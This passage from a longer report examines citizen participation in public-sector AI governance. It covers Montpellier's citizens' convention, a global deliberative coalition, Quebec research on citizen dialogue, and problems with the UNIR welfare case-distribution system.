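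Montpellier's convention began after the city banned its staff from using ChatGPT in spring 2023, partly to provoke a debate. A committee of experts then advised the city to consult its residents. Forty citizens met for 30 hours over three weekends between November 2023 and February 2024. Nantel writes that the city selected them by lot, but Montpellier's deputy mayor Séverine Saint-Martin said at a hearing transcribed in Ville de Paris' *Paris, l'IA et la participation citoyenne* (2025) that it had used a company that supplies panels. The group had equal numbers of men and women and of four age groups, but she did not claim that it was strictly representative. The city excluded people who worked in digital technology so they wouldn't dominate the discussion.

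Montpellier Méditerranée Métropole's citizens' opinion, *Quelle intelligence artificielle au service des habitants et du territoire* (2024), is more detailed than the Belgian vision. The citizens wanted the authority to use AI for climate policy only if there was no less damaging alternative without AI. They wanted public servants to keep making the final decisions and residents to always be able to reach one of them. Above all, they asked for an ethics committee to examine every important AI project before it starts and publish its opinion alongside the authority's decision.

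Thirteen of them thought the authority should also consult residents directly on sensitive projects, while twenty thought seats for citizens on the committee would be enough. They also could not agree on AI-assisted video surveillance. Manu Reynaud, the deputy mayor for digital affairs, said at the hearing that agreement would have taken more time. Residents who are often stopped by the police may want something different from the majority on surveillance, and three weekends of seeking consensus gave those residents no particular protection.

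Montpellier has the clearest results of the three. Nantel reports that the convention led to a data and AI strategy and an advisory ethics committee for sensitive projects. The citizens had wanted the committee to be independent of politics, but the authority seems not to have accepted that condition, since Nantel lists elected officials among the members. A project that the committee had stopped or altered would be better evidence of its influence than its existence, but Nantel does not mention one.

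Timing and decision-making power probably explain much of the difference from Belgium. Montpellier's elected officials were due to vote on a strategy some months after the convention and had the power to adopt the convention's proposals. The Belgian government was one of 27, and the law was already agreed. Even in Montpellier, the choice was limited from the start. Saint-Martin told the hearing that the authority would inevitably use AI tools, so the citizens were advising on which uses and under what conditions. Effective participation would also have left open the option of not using AI at all.

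### The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance

The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance is the most ambitious plan and the furthest from any body with the power to act on it. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run the Belgian panel, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched the coalition during the Paris summit. The event programme lists Gentelet as a speaker at the launch on 11 February 2025, but that is not evidence that she helped design the project.

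Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* sets a goal of involving over 10,000 citizens from more than 100 countries, with support from the French, Swiss and British governments. Two of the consultancy's staff explain the method in Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives*. The first cycle, planned for 2025 and 2026, would combine local citizen dialogues with a global deliberative poll, in which organisers survey people before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it. Each country's participants would reflect its population by age, gender and education.

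Missions Publiques has experience on this scale from We, the Internet, an earlier project it started in which more than 5,500 people in 77 countries discussed the future of the internet. The Coalition has a much shorter record. Around the time of the launch, it held an assembly of about 70 students, organised by the École normale supérieure and Yale University. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central to* (2026) describes a March 2026 event where the Coalition's representative presented the project. The Coalition does not appear to have published results from the 10,000-person cycle by early December 2026.

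The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is one natural audience for those results, and the Coalition's founders had cited it as a reason for their project. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that it held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Before the session, Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, was still calling for a commitment to make public participation part of global AI governance. He proposed a permanent citizens' track linking local deliberation to international meetings. Without such a link, governments could welcome the results of even a completed poll of 10,000 people and take no further action, as Belgium's partners could with the work of sixty people.

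## Citizen dialogue on AI in Quebec's public services

Quebec's government uses algorithms in many public services but has given residents few chances to discuss them. The province's public register lists 258 algorithms, according to *Encadrer l’usage de l’IA dans les services publics* (Nantel, Poisson and colleagues, 2026), a brief from Obvia to the provincial ombudsman. Some help schools prevent pupils from dropping out, and others help the tax agency decide which files to check. The register follows from a rule requiring public bodies to declare any project that uses AI (Gouvernement du Québec, 2024). Lyne Nantel and Esther Poisson drafted the brief, and Gentelet reviewed it with Hugo Loiseau, a professor at the Université de Sherbrooke.

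In October 2024 the government also announced a public consultation, online and in person, on digital identity and AI in its services. Gouvernement du Québec's *Identité numérique et intelligence artificielle* (2024) states that the aim was to measure the public's perception, understanding and acceptance of both. Residents would have had less than 30 days to respond online, but the government cancelled the consultation. Nantel and colleagues do not say why.

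### The study with Communautique

Obvia and Communautique, a community organisation, then asked how citizens would want to take part in decisions about AI in government. Gentelet, Raquel Peñalosa, Manon Aigoin, Marie-Chantale Dion and Janah Hajjsleiman wrote the resulting report, *Imaginer un dialogue citoyen sur l'IA dans les services publics* (2025). Obvia's *Citizen perspective on the deployment of responsible and trustworthy AI* describes two planned meetings. Citizens would give their views and imagine scenarios for government services at the first, then turn the scenarios into prototypes of responsible AI use at the second.

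One workshop dealt with the public register. In its December 2025 briefing note, Obvia quotes a participant who discovered that AI was much more widespread than they had thought and who saw no transparency in how the government used it. The register was already public, so publishing a list evidently does not inform people who have no reason to look for it.

Neither the project page nor the two Obvia documents that cite the study give the number of participants or explain how the organisers recruited them. Nantel and colleagues call the study exploratory, and its recommendations are best read as proposals from a small study rather than a measure of what Quebecers want.

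Gentelet and her co-authors make four criticisms of the province's past consultations, which took the form of forums, surveys and calls for contributions:

- They are usually one-off events with only a weak link to any decision.
- They mostly reach people who already know the subject, and AI professionals are overrepresented.
- They rarely let participants learn about an issue, argue about it and write proposals together.
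- Organisers seldom follow up or tell participants what happened to their contributions.

In its note, Obvia also applies these criticisms to the federal government's "national sprint", the October 2025 call for comments on its AI strategy. The sprint relied on a survey largely about AI's economic impact, according to an Obvia announcement about civil society's response. More than 160 organisations and experts, including Gentelet, signed an open letter that month asking for a broader and deeper process. Civil society organisations later launched their own public consultation, which can cover questions the federal survey left out, though the government has no obligation to respond to it.

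The note applies a looser standard to its foreign examples. It presents the British government's annual survey of attitudes to AI as inclusive governance, although a survey allows no more debate in Britain than in Quebec.

### Five conditions for a good dialogue

The study also sets out what a better process would need. Nantel and colleagues summarise its conditions as follows:

- **Information:** citizens learn how AI works and what effects it has.
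- **Permanent forums:** the government creates formal, lasting places to discuss the AI tools it deploys.
- **Varied formats:** people can take part in different ways, so that the process does not suit only one kind of participant.
- **Real cases:** participants discuss actual public services instead of hypothetical questions.
- **Practical knowledge:** organisers treat experience on the ground as expertise, including on whether a service needs AI at all.

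The preference for real cases is in some tension with a project that planned to start from imagined scenarios, and Obvia's note also recommends scenarios for helping beginners discuss complicated subjects. Real cases and scenarios can be combined if the scenario concerns a particular service. People who have applied for welfare can say much more about a proposed change to the application process than about "AI in government".

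The December note turns these conditions into measures officials could adopt. It recommends that ministries give citizens seats on existing committees, publish consultation results and fund local deliberation with municipalities. Libraries could host workshops or help people consult the register. The note also cautions officials against using AI's complexity as an excuse to avoid participation, and against waiting for a perfectly representative group before starting.

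Talks at an earlier Obvia event help explain why practical knowledge may not reach decision-makers. *Synthèse des Rencontres inégalités et intelligence artificielle* (Landrys, 2025) summarises the meetings, held in Montreal on 31 October and 1 November 2024, which brought together more than sixty people, including researchers and members of civil society. Caroline Lequesne, a researcher at Université Côte d'Azur, described how software that suggests police patrols comes to organise the officers' work. Trained employees may notice its mistakes, but untrained employees with high productivity targets tend to follow it without question. She also described a feedback loop in fraud detection, in which systems that look mainly for small frauds produce more data on poor people, which leads the systems to target them more often.

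If Lequesne is right, a ministry can't assume that its staff will report problems, and it would also need to hear from the people they serve. The meetings did not test a way to do this.

### UNIR and social assistance

Quebec's welfare ministry, the Ministère de l'Emploi et de la Solidarité sociale (MESS), used to give each person on social assistance an agent responsible for their file. It has replaced this arrangement with a system called UNIR. When a claimant in a small town sends in a new lease, for example, a contractor scans it into her electronic file, and the system creates a task, gives it a priority and adds it to a single pool for the whole province. The task goes to an available agent with the right skills, who may be hundreds of kilometres away. If she sends a medical certificate the following week, a different agent may deal with it.

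In records released under Quebec's access-to-information law, MESS (2026) puts the cost of the project at C$31.5 million. An internal review from July 2025, included in those records, presents UNIR as fairer to claimants because waiting times no longer need to depend on where they live. UNIR also lets agents in one region help another region that has trouble recruiting. These are real advantages for someone whose local office is short-staffed.

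UNIR appears to be simpler automation and not AI in the usual sense. The review describes scanned files, a pool of tasks and an algorithm that distributes them, but no machine learning, and agents still process the tasks. Nantel and colleagues recognise the distinction and say that many of their concerns apply to both kinds of system, but their discussion of bias from training data does not clearly apply to UNIR. A duty to consult people about "AI" could also fail to cover a system that changes their lives as much as UNIR has.

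On 26 March 2026, the Radio-Canada programme *Enquête* broadcast complaints about UNIR from claimants and support workers. Nantel and colleagues report that people have to explain their situation again to each new agent, which can be humiliating. They also mention delays, administrative errors and lost documents. A week after the broadcast, Quebec's professional order of social workers and family therapists (OTSTCFQ) wrote to the minister. In *Préoccupations en lien avec le système informatique UNIR* (2026), the order warned that the system might in some cases interrupt services and cause distress, and asked for a rigorous review to measure the problem.

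The order was right to ask for measurement. Its letter relied on testimony in the programme, and neither the letter nor Obvia's brief gives the number of people affected or compares error rates before and after UNIR. The way the system distributes work makes people repeat their story, so this problem is probably common. Lost documents and late payments could have other causes, including problems that existed when the files were on paper.

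Obvia's brief mentions no reply from the ministry to the broadcast. The ministry had admitted several problems in its July 2025 review, which predates the broadcast. It had wanted to run a pilot project first but dropped the idea because finding a scanning contractor had taken about 18 months and the Treasury Board's deadline was approaching. It had also postponed a change that would have helped the algorithm identify tasks, and the profile each one required, more accurately. The ministry had still not made that change when it completed the review, six months after the project ended.

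### What dialogue could have changed

Permanent forums might have been the most useful of the five conditions, because UNIR took more than eight years to plan and build. During the pandemic, the ministry split its single application form for social assistance into several. Tests in June 2024 showed that the new system created a separate task for each form, so one application could generate many. Nobody consulted when the ministry designed the system in 2018 could have foreseen this. A standing group of claimants and the organisations that help them would have known about the new forms years before the tests. But the ministry found the fault itself and planned a correction, so here the group might only have saved it time.

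By discussing real cases, participants could have found problems that software tests aren't designed to detect. They could have followed one anonymised application from the first form to the first payment and counted how often the applicant had to explain an illness or a separation. Laval and Mauricie, the first two regions to use the system, would have been obvious places to do this before the ministry extended the system to the other regions.

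An online questionnaire would have missed many of the people who have the most trouble with digital services, so the ministry would have needed to telephone claimants or meet them at places they already go, such as food banks. It would also have needed to tell them beforehand that they were about to lose their assigned agent, and how to get a mistake corrected. Even after the broadcast, when someone requested the ministry's analyses of risks to vulnerable clients, it released only the pages on the project's objectives and performance indicators from the one document it had identified. It withheld the rest under an exemption for commercial and technical information.

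The ministry sought practical knowledge only from its own staff. It set up three committees to gather the views of "users": one for senior managers, one for agents and team leaders, and one for the people responsible for the rollout in each region. None was for claimants or community organisations.

No one can know whether the ministry would have acted on what claimants told it. Claimants could probably have won better notices and a contact person for complicated cases. But a forum that could only suggest improvements would not have reversed the loss of the assigned agent, because sharing files among all agents was the purpose of the project.

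Quebec's ombudsman, the Protecteur du citoyen, is investigating both AI and simpler algorithms in public services, so systems like UNIR are within its scope. It asked researchers, organisations and people with relevant expertise to send briefs by 15 July 2026. It does not appear to have published a report by early December. Anyone can complain to the office about a public service, but the call for briefs accepted submissions only by email and was likely to attract informed participants like those who already dominate consultations.

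### Whether participation builds trust

Obvia often recommends participation as a way to increase trust in public-sector AI. Trust is clearly needed, since nearly 45% of respondents in a 2025 Quebec survey cited by Nantel and colleagues did not favour the provincial government's use of AI. The evidence that participation would increase trust is much weaker.

The brief gives results from a survey of 2,020 people about digital identity, a planned way for residents to prove who they are when using government services. At first, 12.3% were fully open to using it, 64.7% were open on certain conditions and 23.1% were not open at all. The researchers then proposed conditions, and after two rounds nearly 95% said they were open, so most of those who had refused outright must have changed their answers.

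The conditions that increased support most were better security, shorter waits for services, fewer places holding personal information, easier communication with the government, and access to all services from one place. None of these gives citizens a part in decisions. The survey therefore shows that people respond to promises of safeguards and better service, but not that they would trust a system more because other citizens had helped design it. Respondents might also be less supportive after a data leak.

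Focus groups provide a little more support for one of the study's conditions. According to Nantel and colleagues, people generally believed that the government wanted to protect their data but doubted that it could, partly because earlier projects had failed. Other research they cite found that people trusted the digital identity project more when they knew more about how it would work and its expected benefits. But information doesn't always have this effect, since the participant who learned about the algorithm register became more critical of the government. Trust rose on the Belgian panel, but the choice of experts may have caused the increase.

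More trust would not always be a good result. If claimants had examined UNIR before its launch and found that it would make them repeat their stories to strangers, they would have had good reason to trust the ministry's plan less. Participation would have worked well if it had then led the ministry to change the plan.

### Acceptance and the power to refuse

Governments often consult people to improve a technology's social acceptability, meaning the public's willingness to accept it. The cancelled 2024 consultation was meant partly to measure acceptability. Obvia's December note also gives acceptability as a reason for dialogue, alongside democracy and the prevention of harm. These reasons support the same process as long as citizens approve of the project or want only minor changes. They conflict when citizens decide that the government shouldn't use the system, because an official seeking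 acceptance will then regard the dialogue as a failure, even if the citizens are right.

Obvia's documents are inconsistent about whether the use of AI is open to question. The Communautique study calls for people with practical knowledge to help judge whether AI is needed, which implies that the answer could be no. The July 2026 brief concludes that the question is not whether the public administration should use AI, but under what conditions. This may be realistic for a government that already has hundreds of algorithms, but it would be a poor starting point for a dialogue about any particular one. A ministry that uses AI to sort tax files can still decide, for example, that welfare claimants need a person who knows them.

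The recommended seats on committees would give citizens a formal role, but the other members could outvote them. Obvia (2026) finds that participation in AI projects for urban transport often stops at public consultations or the passive collection of opinions. A right to refuse, which First Nations chiefs seek by demanding prior consent, would go much further.

There are serious objections to giving a citizens' forum a veto over a system like UNIR. Voters can't remove the forum's members as they can a government, and claimants in well-staffed regions might block a change that would help claimants elsewhere. But people on social assistance can't go to another ministry if the service gets worse, and they are a small part of the electorate. A reasonable compromise would be to let the forum suspend a rollout until the minister had published a response to its objections. The government would still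 make the final decision, but would have to defend it before the system was in place.

Individuals could also have a way to refuse. Nantel and colleagues want public services to offer an offline alternative that is as fast, accessible and good as the digital one. For an online form, a counter with enough staff might do. It would not be enough with UNIR, because the ministry scans paper documents into the same system and sends the resulting tasks to the same pool. A claimant could avoid UNIR only if she had the right to keep her own agent.
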